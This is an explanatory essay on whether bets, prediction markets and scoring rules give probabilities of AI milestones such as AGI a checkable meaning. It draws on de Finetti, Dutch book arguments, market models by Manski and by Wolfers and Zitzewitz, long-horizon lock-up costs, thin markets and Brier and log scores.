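# Do bets and prediction markets give probabilities of AI milestones operational meaning?

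## How a bet turns a probability into something that can be checked

People who follow artificial intelligence (AI) often state probabilities for AI milestones, which are dated claims about what AI will do or cause. A milestone may be as narrow as a gold-medal score at a mathematics olympiad or as broad as artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a system that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. Some people back their probabilities with money, either by betting with one another or by trading in prediction markets, where people buy and sell contracts that pay out if a stated event happens. For about a century, some philosophers and statisticians have argued that a bet can give a probability operational meaning, which means that a procedure people could carry out connects the number to something they can observe.

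Suppose a researcher says in 2026 that there is a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2030. It is hard to name an observation that would contradict her, because she allowed for AGI arriving by then and gave an 80% chance that it wouldn't. She and her critics may not even agree on whether it has arrived, since "AGI" has no fixed test. Her forecast is also hard to interpret long before 2031. The 20% is her subjective probability, a number from 0 to 1 that expresses how strongly she expects the event, and nobody can inspect it directly. A colleague who says 35% may expect AGI more strongly than she does, or may just use numbers more loosely.

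### Belief as a price

The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey, in "Truth and Probability" (written in 1926), and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, in a 1937 essay, independently proposed similar ways to measure a person's degree of belief by the bets they would accept. Suppose a contract pays $1 if AGI arrives by the end of 2030 and nothing otherwise. If a researcher would be equally willing to buy or sell it for 20 cents, her degree of belief that AGI will arrive by then is 0.20.

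A price shows a person's probability only if they would both buy and sell at it. Someone who would only buy at 20 cents may think the event very likely, and someone who would only sell at that price may think it close to impossible. Someone who would buy at 15 cents and sell at 30, but do neither in between, has shown a range rather than a single number.

Readers of de Finetti disagree about how literally to take the word "definition". On the usual reading, he held that a person's degree of belief is the price at which they would bet. Berkovitz, in *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability*, argues that this reading is wrong. De Finetti wanted an operational definition, inspired by physics and particularly by Einstein's treatment of simultaneity, but he explained the phrase as "a definition based on a criterion which allows us to measure it". On Berkovitz's reading, the opinion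 exists before anyone offers a bet, and the bet is an instrument for observing it.

Berkovitz's best evidence that betting odds measure a belief, rather than being the belief itself, is that de Finetti worried they could measure it badly. He was concerned that the value of money to a person does not rise in proportion to the amount, that people may not care enough about a small bet to think it through, and that a bettor facing a clever bookmaker has reasons to hide an honest opinion. These worries would make no sense if the odds were the belief. In 1937 de Finetti thought it "trivial and obvious" that betting reveals a person's probability, but Berkovitz notes that he later became less sure and preferred another method of measurement.

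In his 1929 postscript, *Probability and Partial Belief*, Ramsey gave up the psychological view he had taken in "Truth and Probability", that subjective probability describes a state of mind. He now treated it as a consistency condition within the theory that people act to maximise expected utility, which is the average value to them of the possible outcomes, weighted by probability.

The measuring view is more useful for AI forecasts because it lets us ask whether a particular bet measures well. It also fits the fact that most people who state AI probabilities never bet on them. De Finetti required only that experiments be "at least conceptually feasible", so a hypothetical bet could give the researcher's 20% a meaning in his sense. But a hypothetical bet pays nobody and leaves no record for a critic to examine in 2031.

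### What a Dutch book proves

If beliefs correspond to prices, some sets of beliefs guarantee a loss that anyone can calculate. Suppose the researcher values the claim on AGI by the end of 2030 at 40 cents, and the opposite claim, which pays $1 if AGI does not arrive by then, at 70 cents. A bookmaker sells her both for $1.10. Exactly one of them will pay $1, so she loses 10 cents whether or not AGI arrives in time. If her two prices had added up to 90 cents, the bookmaker would have bought both claims from her for that amount, and she would have owed $1. A set of bets that guarantees one side a net loss is called a Dutch book.

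This kind of error is easy to spot when the two prices appear together, but harder to spot in forecasts about dates. Suppose she gives 10% to AGI first arriving in 2029 and 15% to its first arriving in 2030, but on another day gives 20% to its first arriving in either year. The bookmaker sells her the two single-year claims for 25 cents in total and buys from her, for 20 cents, a claim covering both years.

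| When AGI first arrives | Her single-year claims pay her | She pays on the two-year claim | Net, after the prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | $1 | $1 | −$0.05 |
| 2030 | $1 | $1 | −$0.05 |
| Neither year | $0 | $0 | −$0.05 |

Each of these bets looks fair to her by the number she gave for it. Together they cost her 5 cents in every case.

The axioms of probability require that every probability lie between 0 and 1, that a certain truth have probability 1, and that the probabilities of two incompatible events add up to the probability that one or the other occurs. If a person's prices break any of these rules, some set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss to one side. This general result is the Dutch Book theorem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* proves one axiom at a time. Lehman and Kemeny independently proved the converse in 1955, which is roughly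 that if the prices obey the rules, no finite set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss.

The theorem requires consistent probabilities, not accurate ones. A person who gives AGI by 2030 a probability of 0.01 and its absence 0.99 is safe from a Dutch book, and so is a person with the two numbers swapped, although at least one of them must be badly misjudging the evidence. The philosopher Alan Hájek objects that a theory with so few requirements permits states of mind "that we would normally call crazy". Berkovitz replies that de Finetti also wanted probabilities to come from rigorous reasoning on all the available information. Berkovitz may well be right about de Finetti, but this extra requirement doesn't follow from the Dutch book argument, and a bookmaker can't enforce it.

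Even the case for consistency has gaps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that the sure loss occurs only if someone places the bets and someone settles them, and an inconsistent person can decline to bet. Hájek also points out that inconsistent prices allow a sure gain as readily as a sure loss, because the same bets taken in the opposite directions make money for the person who posted the prices (he calls this the "Czech Book"). He repairs the argument by assuming that people accept any bet they consider fair or better than fair, which restores the asymmetry between sure loss and sure gain. In practice, inconsistency is likely to lose a person money only when they have to trade at their posted prices against opponents who are looking for profit.

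A sensible bet can also differ from a sensible belief. Suppose a mathematician must post odds on an unproved statement that she knows is either a logical truth or a logical falsehood. Any price strictly between $0 and $1 exposes her to a certain loss, because the answer is already fixed and an opponent may know it. A price of exactly $0 or $1 might avoid that loss. Yet if her evidence is mixed, the reasonable degree of confidence is surely somewhere in the middle, so her best odds would reflect her opinion poorly.

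### Contracts, odds and settlement

Prediction markets trade this same $1 claim in a standard form, the binary contract. The holder of the YES side collects $1 if a stated event happens, and the holder of the NO side collects it otherwise. Fees aside, the two sides cost $1 together, because any other total would offer someone a sure profit, as in the researcher's case above. If YES and NO came to 90 cents, anyone could buy both and be sure of a 10-cent profit. If they came to $1.10, anyone able to put up a dollar to back a new pair could sell both sides and keep the extra 10 cents. Traders look for such gaps, and their trades tend to close them.

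Settlement is the decision on whether the event happened, together with the payment that follows. Many platforms call the decision "resolution". The parties need written settlement criteria that specify what counts as the event, the deadline, and who decides. A private wager has the same parts, even if the criteria are one line in an email and the judge is a mutual friend.

Private bettors usually quote stakes or odds and not a price per dollar, so some conversion is necessary. Suppose Ana puts up $300 that a milestone will occur by a certain date and Ben puts up $700 that it will not. The winner takes everything. If *p* is the probability of the milestone, Ana's expected gain in dollars is

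700*p* − 300(1 − *p*),

and this equals zero when *p* = 300/(300 + 700) = 0.30. That is her break-even probability, the one at which the bet has an expected gain of zero before anyone considers interest, risk or the changing value of money. In general it is a person's own stake divided by the sum of both stakes. For Ben it is 0.70, as a probability that the milestone does *not* occur, which comes to the same thing. Philosophers know this fraction as the betting quotient, and they sometimes use "stake" for the whole pot, so formulas from the two literatures can look different when they agree.

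At odds of 4 to 1 against an event, a bettor who backs it risks $1 to win $4, so the break-even probability is 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. Misreading these odds as one quarter gives 25%. This error is small for long shots but large near even odds. At 1 to 1, it gives 100% instead of 50%.

The stakes of a bet give only a limit on each bettor's probability. Suppose Ana's probability is 0.45 and Ben's is 0.10. At stakes that imply a probability of 0.30, she expects to gain $150 on average and he expects to gain $200, so both are happy to bet even though neither believes the probability is 0.30. An onlooker who sees only the stakes can infer, at best, that Ana's probability is at least 0.30 and Ben's is at most 0.30.

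### Three links

For a bet to tie a stated AI probability to the world, three connections have to hold.

The odds or price a person accepts must reflect her belief. The researcher may assign a probability of 0.20 and still refuse to pay 20 cents, because she dislikes risk or could earn a return on the money before 2031. De Finetti's concerns about measurement also apply here. A market price adds another complication because it results from trades among many people with different beliefs and different amounts to spend.

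The price must then lead to a payment at settlement. Both parties must still be able to pay when the date comes, and someone must decide who won in a way that both will accept. The money must also still be worth having, which it may not be under some of the outcomes that people predict for AI. A bettor has little reason to get the price right if nobody will settle the bet or if the winnings will be useless to her.

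Finally, the settlement criteria have to match the milestone people care about. De Finetti assigned probabilities only to verifiable events, a part of his theory that Berkovitz thinks almost all of his interpreters have overlooked. By that standard, "AGI by 2030" can't yet be assigned a probability. A contract has to replace it with something checkable, such as a score on a named test or the verdict of a named panel, and the price then applies to that substitute.

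The probability that a contract pays can differ widely from the probability of AGI. Suppose the researcher still gives AGI a 20% chance. She thinks there is a 90% chance that the contract's criteria will be met if AGI arrives, and a 25% chance that some lesser system will meet them if it does not. Her probability that the contract pays is 0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.25 = 0.38, so she should value YES at 38 cents. Anyone who reads that price as her probability of AGI will nearly double it, even though she priced the contract honestly.

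### How little one event can show

Even if all three links hold and the contract settles YES, the researcher's 20% is not refuted, because events with a probability of 20% happen one time in five. A single settled event can refute only a probability of 0 or 1. Because a person can win with a poor estimate or lose with an excellent one, the payment shows only who won the bet.

Collecting many events provides more evidence. If she gives 20% to each of 100 unrelated events, about 20 should happen, and chance alone will seldom move the count by more than 8 in either direction. If 45 happen, her probabilities were far too low. This test works less well for AI milestones because they are related. A single unexpected advance can bring dozens of them forward together, so a hundred settled questions may provide only as much evidence as a handful of unrelated ones.

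The other way is to compare forecasters on the same event. Suppose she gave the milestone 20% and a colleague gave it 60%. If it happens, he will have given the outcome three times the probability she did. If it doesn't, she will have given the outcome twice the probability he did, 80% against 40%. Such comparisons can be kept as a running record using proper scoring rules, which are formulas for grading forecasts after the event. An advantage on one question doesn't settle who is the better forecaster, but advantages on separate questions multiply. If the colleague had the same threefold advantage on five unrelated milestones, he would have given the full set of outcomes 243 times the probability she did.

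## Theory: what odds and market prices say about beliefs

Comparisons like these require the probabilities people hold, but a record of bets shows only the odds they accepted. The two can differ for one person, and they can differ more in a market with thousands of traders.

### One person's odds

A risk-averse person minds losing a given sum more than she enjoys winning it, so she wants better than fair odds on a large bet. Suppose the researcher who gives AGI by the end of 2030 a 20% chance has $10,000 and values money logarithmically, so that every doubling of her wealth is worth the same to her. Suppose also that she doesn't mind waiting until 2031 to be paid, and that a dollar is equally useful to her whether or not AGI arrives. She would pay almost exactly 20 cents on the dollar for a contract that pays $50 if AGI arrives by then. For a contract that pays $5,000, she would pay at most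 $834, or about 17 cents on the dollar, and she would want at least $1,248, or about 25 cents on the dollar, to sell one. Her probability is exactly 20% throughout, but an onlooker might conclude from the prices for the larger contract that it is a vague "somewhere between 17% and 25%".

Small stakes largely remove this distortion, but de Finetti worried that people don't think hard about small bets. Small stakes also don't correct for whether a person dislikes or enjoys gambling.

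Eriksson and Hájek, in *What are degrees of belief?* (2007), make a more basic objection than distortion. They argue that a disposition to bet is not the same thing as a belief. A person who has vowed never to gamble won't accept any odds on AGI, yet she can think it unlikely, plan her career on that basis, and be surprised if it comes. They also reject the more modest view, which they associate with the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, that betting behaviour measures degrees of belief. They conclude that "degree of belief" should be a primitive concept, which a theory uses without defining it in other terms.

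The usual reply, which Berkovitz finds in de Finetti, is that bets help us observe beliefs but don't define them. Since Eriksson and Hájek also attack the view that bets measure belief, we can claim only that odds are good evidence of belief under conditions people can check, not that they always measure it. Similarly, a thermometer reads too high in direct sunlight, and people who know this move it into the shade. Readers of AI bets need only this kind of evidence, which is compatible with the idea that belief is primitive.

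*The interference problem for the betting interpretation of degrees of belief* discusses how a bet can also change what it is meant to measure. A person's confidence that an event will happen may differ from her confidence that it would happen if she bet on it. Suppose an engineer gives her team a 30% chance of reaching a certain benchmark score by December. With $20,000 at stake, she would work weekends, and she thinks the chance would then be 40%. She would therefore be willing to pay 35 cents for YES, but that price is not a lower limit on her present confidence. This matters for AI milestones because many of the people who know most about them are also trying to achieve them.

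### What a price reveals when traders bet everything

The probability implied by a market price need not be one that any trader believes. The Iowa Electronic Markets, a small academic exchange, has offered contracts on American elections since 1988, and economists who studied it began calling the prices "market probabilities". In *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, Manski (2004) asked what justified the phrase. He found that the economists had offered no formal analysis, so he provided one for a very simple market.

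His traders are risk-neutral, which means they care only about how much they expect to win on average. They disagree about the probability of the event, and each has a fixed budget unrelated to her beliefs. No trader is large enough to move the price. Such a trader spends her whole budget on YES if she thinks the event is even slightly more likely than the price implies, and on NO if she thinks it is slightly less likely.

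Suppose 1,000 traders have $100 each, and a YES contract costs 13 cents and a NO contract 87 cents. Every YES contract needs a matching NO contract. If 130 traders think the probability is above 13%, they spend $13,000 on 100,000 YES contracts. The other 870 spend $87,000 on 100,000 NO contracts. The two sides match, so the market settles at 13 cents. If 200 traders had thought the probability was above 13%, they would have wanted more YES contracts than the other 800 could match, and the price would have risen.

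In general, let π be the price, *s* the share of traders who believe more than π, and *y* each trader's budget. The two sides match when

*sy*/π = (1 − *s*)*y*/(1 − π),

and the only solution is *s* = π. The price equals the share of traders whose probability is higher than the price.

This is consistent with a wide range of average beliefs. At 13 cents, 13% of traders put the probability above 13% and the other 87% put it below. The average is lowest if those 87% think the event impossible and the rest are barely above the price, which gives 0.13 × 0.13, or about 1.7%. It is highest if the 87% are all just below the price and the rest are certain of the event, which gives 0.87 × 0.13 + 0.13 × 1, or about 24%. In general, the limits are π² and 2π − π², and the price π lies halfway between them. The range is widest at 50 cents, where the average belief could be anything from 25% to 75%.

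Manski applied this to a real contract that paid out if Saddam Hussein had lost power in Iraq by June 2003. In October 2002 it traded at 75 cents, and other economists had read prices of this kind as the probability of war. On Manski's assumptions, three quarters of the traders thought his removal more than 75% likely, and their average belief could have been anywhere from about 56% to 94%.

The price also doesn't indicate how much the traders disagree. A price of 13 cents could come from a crowd who all think the chance is about 13%, or from one in which 13% are sure that AGI will arrive by the deadline and 87% are sure it won't. This is still true if traders learn from the price, provided each moves their estimate only part of the way towards it, because everyone still bets on the same side and spends the same amount as before.

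If most beliefs are low, Manski's model also puts the price above the average belief. Suppose traders' probabilities are spread evenly from 0% to 20%, so that the average is 10%. The price must equal the share of traders whose probabilities exceed it, which gives a price of about 16.7 cents. Economists call this pattern, in which contracts on unlikely events cost too much and those on likely events too little, the favourite–longshot bias. It arises here without any error of judgment, because optimists can buy many cheap YES contracts while each NO contract costs a sceptic over 80 cents.

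Prices can also respond too little to news. *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?* (Page and Clemen, 2013) credits this result to the economists Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen. Suppose an impressive new AI system leads each trader in the last example to double the odds they give the milestone. The price rises from 16.7 cents to about 25.8, so the odds it implies rise by a factor of only 1.74. This happens because, as YES becomes more expensive, the optimists' money buys fewer contracts and the sceptics' money buys more.

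### What changes when traders bet in proportion

The economists Wolfers and Zitzewitz, whose work Manski had criticised, replied to him in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities* (2006). They thought it unrealistic that a person who sees a one-cent error in a price would stake everything she has on it. In their model, traders choose how much to bet, and in the main version the value they place on money rises with its logarithm, as it did for the researcher above.

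Let *q* be a trader's probability, *y* her wealth, and *x* the number of YES contracts she buys (a negative number stands for NO contracts). She ends with *y* + *x*(1 − π) if the event happens and *y* − *x*π if it doesn't. She chooses *x* to make

*q* log(*y* + *x*(1 − π)) + (1 − *q*) log(*y* − *x*π)

as large as possible, and the answer is

*x* = *y*(*q* − π)/(π(1 − π)).

Her bet is therefore proportional to her wealth and to the gap between her belief and the price. Since every YES contract has a matching NO contract, the *x*'s across all traders sum to zero. The term π(1 − π) is the same for everyone and drops out, so the price equals the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by wealth. If wealth and belief are unrelated, the price is the average belief.

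Weighting beliefs by wealth can affect the price. Suppose nine traders with $10,000 each give a milestone a 40% chance, and one trader with $90,000 gives it 10%. The average belief is 37%, but the price is 25 cents. Wolfers and Zitzewitz point out that the weighting may improve the forecast if people who have judged well in the past have become richer. But a reader who wants to know what people think gets an average weighted by wealth, and investors who got rich from AI may not hold typical views about it.

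The exact equality does not hold for other attitudes to risk. Whelan (2023), in *How Do Prediction Market Fees Affect Prices and Participants?*, cites a proof by Xue-Zhong He and Nicolas Treich that, within a standard family of risk preferences, only the logarithmic one makes price and average belief equal in general. Wolfers and Zitzewitz calculated how large the gap would be under other preferences. When beliefs were spread evenly over ten percentage points, the gap was typically within one point, though it was larger for risk-neutral traders. Wider disagreement increased the gaps. The gap vanished when beliefs centred on 50% and stayed very small for prices between 20 and 80 cents. Bold traders pulled prices towards 50 cents, while cautious ones pushed them towards 0 or $1.

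Wolfers and Zitzewitz also looked for evidence on how prices relate to people's beliefs in practice. On the eve of the 2004 American presidential election, a contract on George W. Bush's re-election cost 55 cents, and polls found that about 62% of the public thought he was the likelier winner. The two economists calculated the average beliefs that fitted both facts under seven assumptions about risk and three about how beliefs were distributed. The results all fell between 54% and 59%, which is reassuringly close to the price, though a price so near 50 cents is an easy case.

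In a football contest, entrants stated a probability for every National Football League game in a season, under a scoring rule that rewarded honesty. Each game had about 1,320 entrants on average. Wolfers and Zitzewitz removed those who kept answering 0% or 100%, then compared the remaining entrants' probabilities with prices from a real-money market. Prices stayed close to the average stated belief, and where they differed, prices were further from 50%. This is evidence against Manski's risk-neutral model, which predicts a gap in the opposite direction, but it is limited because the entrants were not the people trading in the market.

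Their other source of beliefs, a University of Michigan survey, is closer to the situation with AI. It asked consumers how likely a $1,000 investment in shares was to grow by at least 10% in a year. The average answer was 31%, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. Because beliefs varied so widely, the model's price depended heavily on how cautious the traders were. Assuming moderately cautious traders gave the closest match to the price of comparable stock options. People who forecast AGI may well disagree at least as much as those consumers.

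Manski suggested that his assumptions might be a "best-case scenario", but Wolfers and Zitzewitz call them a worst case. The difference comes mostly from one assumption about how much traders stake when they disagree with the price. If they all stake everything, the price reflects how many of them are optimistic, whereas if they stake in proportion to their disagreement, it is their average belief. Real traders fall in between, so Wolfers and Zitzewitz seem closer to right about ordinary contracts. But they acknowledge that prices are less reliable near $0 or $1, when beliefs vary widely, and when something limits how much people trade.

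All three conditions are likely on a cheap, long-dated AI contract. At a price of 13 cents, a proportional bettor with $10,000 who thinks the chance is 20% buys 6,189 YES contracts for $805. A bettor with the same wealth who thinks the chance is 6%, and so disagrees with the price by the same amount, would have to buy 6,189 NO contracts for $5,385. Few sceptics will put more than half their wealth into one contract to correct an error of seven percentage points. If they hold back while the optimists each spend $805, the price will stay above the average belief.

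Even if a market price exactly matched the average belief of traders, it would cover only the people who chose to trade. Manski suggests asking people for their probabilities directly, since a survey can reach a random sample and show how much people disagree. He also suggests paying them by a proper scoring rule if they need an incentive to answer carefully.

### The cost of waiting

In both models traders learn the result at once. But a contract on AGI by 2030 may tie up a trader's money for years, and the return she could have earned by investing it elsewhere is her lock-up cost. Antweiler, in *Long-Term Prediction Markets* (2012), showed that lock-up cost keeps people from trading, and that it affects the two sides of a contract unequally because they tie up different amounts of money.

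Suppose YES costs 20 cents. A trader who thinks the probability is 22% values YES at 22 cents, so she expects to gain 10% by buying it. A trader who thinks the probability is 18% values NO at 82 cents and can buy it for 80, an expected gain of 2.5%. Both think the price is off by two cents, but the sceptic has to lock up four times as much money to profit from it. If the contract settles next week, both may trade. If it settles in two years and a savings account would pay more than 2.5% but less than 10% over that time, only the optimist has a reason to trade. Sceptics therefore drop out sooner when the price is low and optimists when it is high, which pushes the price towards 50 cents.

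Page and Clemen worked out who doesn't trade. Suppose traders are risk-neutral and hold their contracts until settlement, and money invested elsewhere would grow by a factor *b* in that time. At a price of π, a trader who thinks the event has probability *q* buys YES only if *q* is greater than π*b*, and buys NO only if 1 − *q* is greater than (1 − π)*b*. With *b* = 1.1 and a price of 20 cents, people who believe anything from 12% to 22% don't trade. Eight points of this range lie below the price and only two above it, so most of the people who don't trade would otherwise have pushed the price down.

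Page and Clemen prove the drift towards 50 cents only for small lock-up costs and for beliefs that grow rarer from the price towards 50%, as they do when most people cluster evenly around one view. Prices drifted the same way in simulated markets of 10,000 traders, with *b* at 1.1 and 1.2. They might not do so in a community split into two distant camps.

For distant dates the condition for buying NO leads to a striking result. Let *r* be the yearly return a trader requires and *T* the number of years until settlement, so that *b* = (1 + *r*)^*T*. Now suppose she is certain that the event will not happen, so *q* = 0. A NO contract is then a guaranteed dollar in *T* years, and the most she will pay for it today is the sum that would grow to $1 by then, which is (1 + *r*)^−*T*. NO costs 1 − π, so she buys only if

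π > 1 − (1 + *r*)^−*T*.

A sceptic who requires a return of 5% a year values a dollar paid in five years at 78.4 cents today. She won't pay more than that for NO, so she won't bet against YES when it trades below 21.6 cents. If every sceptic requires that return, a handful of enthusiasts could hold YES at 21 cents even if everyone else were certain that the event would never happen.

This price floor depends only on the required return and the wait:

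| Years to settlement | 4% a year | 5% a year | 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8 cents | 4.8 cents | 9.1 cents |
| 2 | 7.5 cents | 9.3 cents | 17.4 cents |
| 5 | 17.8 cents | 21.6 cents | 37.9 cents |
| 10 | 32.4 cents | 38.6 cents | (no trade) |

The last entry has no price because nobody would trade. At 10% a year, a dollar received in ten years is worth about 39 cents today, so even a person certain of YES and a person certain of NO would each pay no more than that for their side. Together, they would pay less than the dollar needed to fund the contract.

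A sceptic who gives the event some chance needs an even higher YES price before she bets against it. If she gives it 5%, she won't buy NO on the five-year contract until YES costs more than 25.6 cents. Someone certain of the event would pay at most 78.4 cents for YES.

Sceptics won't push the price below the floor, but the floor doesn't by itself raise a price. If nobody wants YES, the price can sit at 2 cents. People who already own YES can also sell to one another below the floor, since those sales need no new NO buyer. But when a five-year contract that pays no interest trades at 20 cents, we can't tell from the price whether traders think the chance is 20% or almost all of them put it near zero.

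Sets of contracts with different deadlines are especially easy to misread. Suppose an exchange lists contracts on AGI within one, two, five and ten years, and enthusiasts keep each price near its floor. At an interest rate of 5% a year, the prices would be about 5, 9, 22 and 39 cents. A reader could take them for a sensible forecast that AGI will become steadily more likely, even if most people with money think it will never happen. The price of the five-year contract would also fall each year as its deadline approached, which could look like growing doubt even if nobody had changed their mind.

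A trader doesn't have to wait for settlement if she can sell her NO contracts sooner at a better price. That shortens the delay she has to account for, but it only helps if she has reason to think other traders will come to agree with her.

As a remedy, Antweiler proposed that the exchange invest traders' cash in a diversified portfolio and pass on the returns. Maresca (2026), in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, reports that the two largest prediction markets have adopted a simpler version, paying interest on open positions. Kalshi, a regulated American exchange, began doing so in October 2024, and Polymarket, where people trade with cryptocurrency, followed in September 2025. When Maresca wrote, Kalshi paid 3.25% and Polymarket paid 4%.

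Interest lowers the floor most for traders who would otherwise keep their money somewhere safe. If a trader requires 5% and the exchange pays 4%, the five-year floor falls from about 22 cents to about 5. A trader who expects 10% from shares still faces a floor of roughly 25 cents. The platforms pay interest on a position's current value, so a trader whose contracts have halved in price receives half the interest.

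Maresca tested the theory in simulated markets whose traders were copies of a large language model, GPT-5.2, instructed to tolerate medium or high risk. Each market had ten traders and ran for ten rounds. Before trading, each trader saw 200 random draws that it could use to estimate the true probability, which was either 5% or 95%. The event was four days away in some markets and two years away in others, and traders could put spare cash into a safe investment or a risky one. An extended version of Antweiler's model predicted a price of about 11.5 cents when the true probability was 5% and the event was two years away.

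Traders did invest less when the wait was longer. By the last round, they held 17% of their wealth in contracts when the event was two years off, compared with 75% when it was four days off. Paying interest raised the two-year figure to 62%. The longer wait made prices less accurate, but by much less than the model predicted. The average error was 2.8 percentage points with a two-year wait and 2.0 points with a four-day wait, a difference of 0.8 points, whereas the theory had suggested about six.

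Maresca concludes that earlier work may have overstated the damage to prices, and Page and Clemen's estimates from real trades are several times larger. Maresca's design may explain part of the gap. All ten traders saw evidence about the same hidden number, so few of them can have been optimistic enough to hold a price well above it. Real AI forecasters start from very different views, and the floor is more likely to affect prices in a market with committed enthusiasts. The simulated traders also risked no money of their own.

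### When few people trade

A thin market has so little money or so few traders that its price can stay wrong, or one person can move it cheaply. Such a market often has no single price. The bid is the most anyone currently offers to pay for YES, the ask is the least anyone will accept for it, and the gap between them is the bid–ask spread. According to Maresca, Kalshi reports the last trade price, while Polymarket uses the midpoint between the bid and the ask. If the bid is 9 cents, the ask is 18 cents, and the last trade was at 18 cents, Kalshi would show 18% and Polymarket would show 13.5%.

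Reading the two quotes as an interval is more accurate. Ignoring fees and the wait for payout, a trader who thought the chance was above 18% would buy, and one who thought it was below 9% would sell. If many attentive traders leave both offers standing, their probabilities likely lie between 9% and 18%. If hardly anyone is watching, the quotes may reflect only what one or two people were willing to offer last week.

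The person who posts the quotes may need a wide spread even when she has a precise opinion. Suppose she thinks the chance of an event is 13%, but suspects that one in five of the people who trade with her already knows the answer, perhaps because they work at the company about to announce it. The others buy or sell at random. If the event is coming, 60% of incoming orders will be to buy, and if it isn't, 40% will be. An order to buy therefore raises her probability from 13% to about 18%, and an order to sell lowers it to about 9%. To break even, she has to sell at about 18 cents and buy at about 9, and the more insiders she suspects, the wider her spread must be.

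Fees widen the band in which nobody trades. In Whelan's model each side pays a fee on every contract, and traders whose beliefs lie within one fee of the price don't trade. Since his traders are right on average, those who stay out are mostly the ones with the most accurate beliefs. Prices still stay close to the true probability over most of the range, because about as many traders leave on one side as on the other. The exception is very unlikely events, where a one-cent fee lowers prices to about 15% below the true probability (a contract worth 2 cents would cost about 1.7), because one cent adds a lot to the cost of a cheap contract. Fees therefore lower the price of a long shot while lock-up cost raises it, and there is no general rule for which effect is larger. Kalshi's fee in 2023 was 7% of π(1 − π), which is about 0.8 cents at a price of 13 cents, and Whelan found that it distorted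 prices less than a flat fee would.

In many thin markets, small possible profits deter traders from correcting prices more than fees do. For example, a well-informed trader might put the probability at 5% for a five-year contract that pays no interest, and find buyers for only 400 YES contracts, at an average of 11 cents. Taking the other side means buying 400 NO contracts at 89 cents each, or $356 in total, for an expected profit of 400 × $0.06 = $24. The same $356 would earn $98 elsewhere at 5% a year. Even if the contract settled tomorrow, $24 would probably be too little to justify an evening spent reading the settlement criteria, so she and everyone else who notices the error leave it uncorrected.

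Defenders of prediction markets can fairly reply that most traders don't need to be rational. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2004) write in *Prediction Markets* that an efficient price requires only the marginal trade, the one that sets the price, to be rational. In a busy market, professionals looking for profit are likely to make that trade, but when correcting an error would earn only $24, a hobbyist or an enthusiast may make it instead.

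The same reasoning applies to deliberate manipulation. If sellers offer only 500 YES contracts below 30 cents, anyone can buy them all for less than $150 and make the milestone look much more likely than it did. Page and Clemen describe a model by Robin Hanson and Ryan Oprea in which manipulators make prices more accurate, because better-informed traders can profit by trading against them. If the contract settles years from now, that profit may be too small to attract them. A trader who thinks the chance is 5% and buys NO at 70 cents expects to earn about 6.3% a year over five years, and could lose her whole stake. If the manipulator keeps the price of YES at 25 cents instead of 30, NO costs 75 cents and her expected return falls to 4.8% a year, which is less than she would earn from an investment that pays 5%.

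## Theory: what scores and betting profits prove

In a thin market, a forecaster with a good estimate may find no worthwhile trades. She can still have her estimate scored with a proper scoring rule, which gives her the best expected score if she reports what she believes.

### Grading a forecast

Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed one of the oldest and best known of these rules. He worked for the United States Weather Bureau and worried about forecasters who were "playing the system" by announcing whatever would earn a good grade. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. (Brier added up the squared differences for rain and for no rain, so his own figures are twice as large as those on the 0-to-1 scale now in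 common use.)

Suppose the researcher believes the probability is *p* and reports *r*. Her score is (1 − *r*)² with probability *p* and *r*² with probability 1 − *p*, so on average she expects

*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*² = (*r* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

She can't change the last term. The term (*r* − *p*)² is zero if she reports *p* and positive otherwise, so she gets the lowest expected score by reporting what she believes. If she believes 20%, her expected score is 0.16 if she reports 20%, 0.17 if she reports 10%, and 0.20 if she reports zero.

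If a forecaster's grade were the absolute difference between her forecast and the outcome, rather than the squared difference, she would do best to report zero whenever she believed the probability was below 50%. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (2005; journal version 2007), Gneiting and Raftery warn against a linear score of this kind "despite its intuitive appeal".

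The log score is the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened, and higher is better. Her expected score is *p* log *r* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *r*), which is also highest at *r* = *p*. If she reports some other *r*, she gives up on average

*p* log(*p*/*r*) + (1 − *p*) log((1 − *p*)/(1 − *r*)).

Statisticians call this quantity the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and with logarithms in base 2 they count it in bits.

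The Brier and log scores differ most on unlikely events. Suppose a milestone happens after one forecaster gave it 1% and another gave it 0.1%. Their Brier scores are nearly the same, at 0.980 and 0.998, but their log scores differ by 3.3 bits because one probability was ten times the other. Gneiting and Raftery explain that the Brier score gives equal weight to every probability at which a person might change course, while the log score gives more weight to those near 0% and 100%. The log score is therefore more relevant to someone deciding whether a 1% risk from AI justifies an expensive precaution.

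A good score requires more than calibration, which is agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies. Brier checked 85 rain forecasts and found poor calibration, since it rained on only half of the occasions when the forecaster gave 80% or more. But where it rains on 30% of days, someone who says 30% every day is perfectly calibrated without distinguishing rainy days from dry ones. In Brier's example of ten forecasts, during a period when it rained three times, the forecasts scored 0.095 on the 0-to-1 scale, better than the 0.21 that a constant forecast of 30% would have scored.

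Gneiting and Raftery also caution that scores are directly comparable only when forecasters answer the same questions. Someone who correctly gives 2% to each of a series of rare events expects a Brier score of about 0.02, while someone who correctly gives 50% to coin flips expects 0.25. Meteorologists try to adjust for difficulty by measuring improvement over a reference forecast, but the adjusted scores are generally not proper. For the adjusted Brier score, though, the advantage of misreporting fades as the number of independent forecasts grows.

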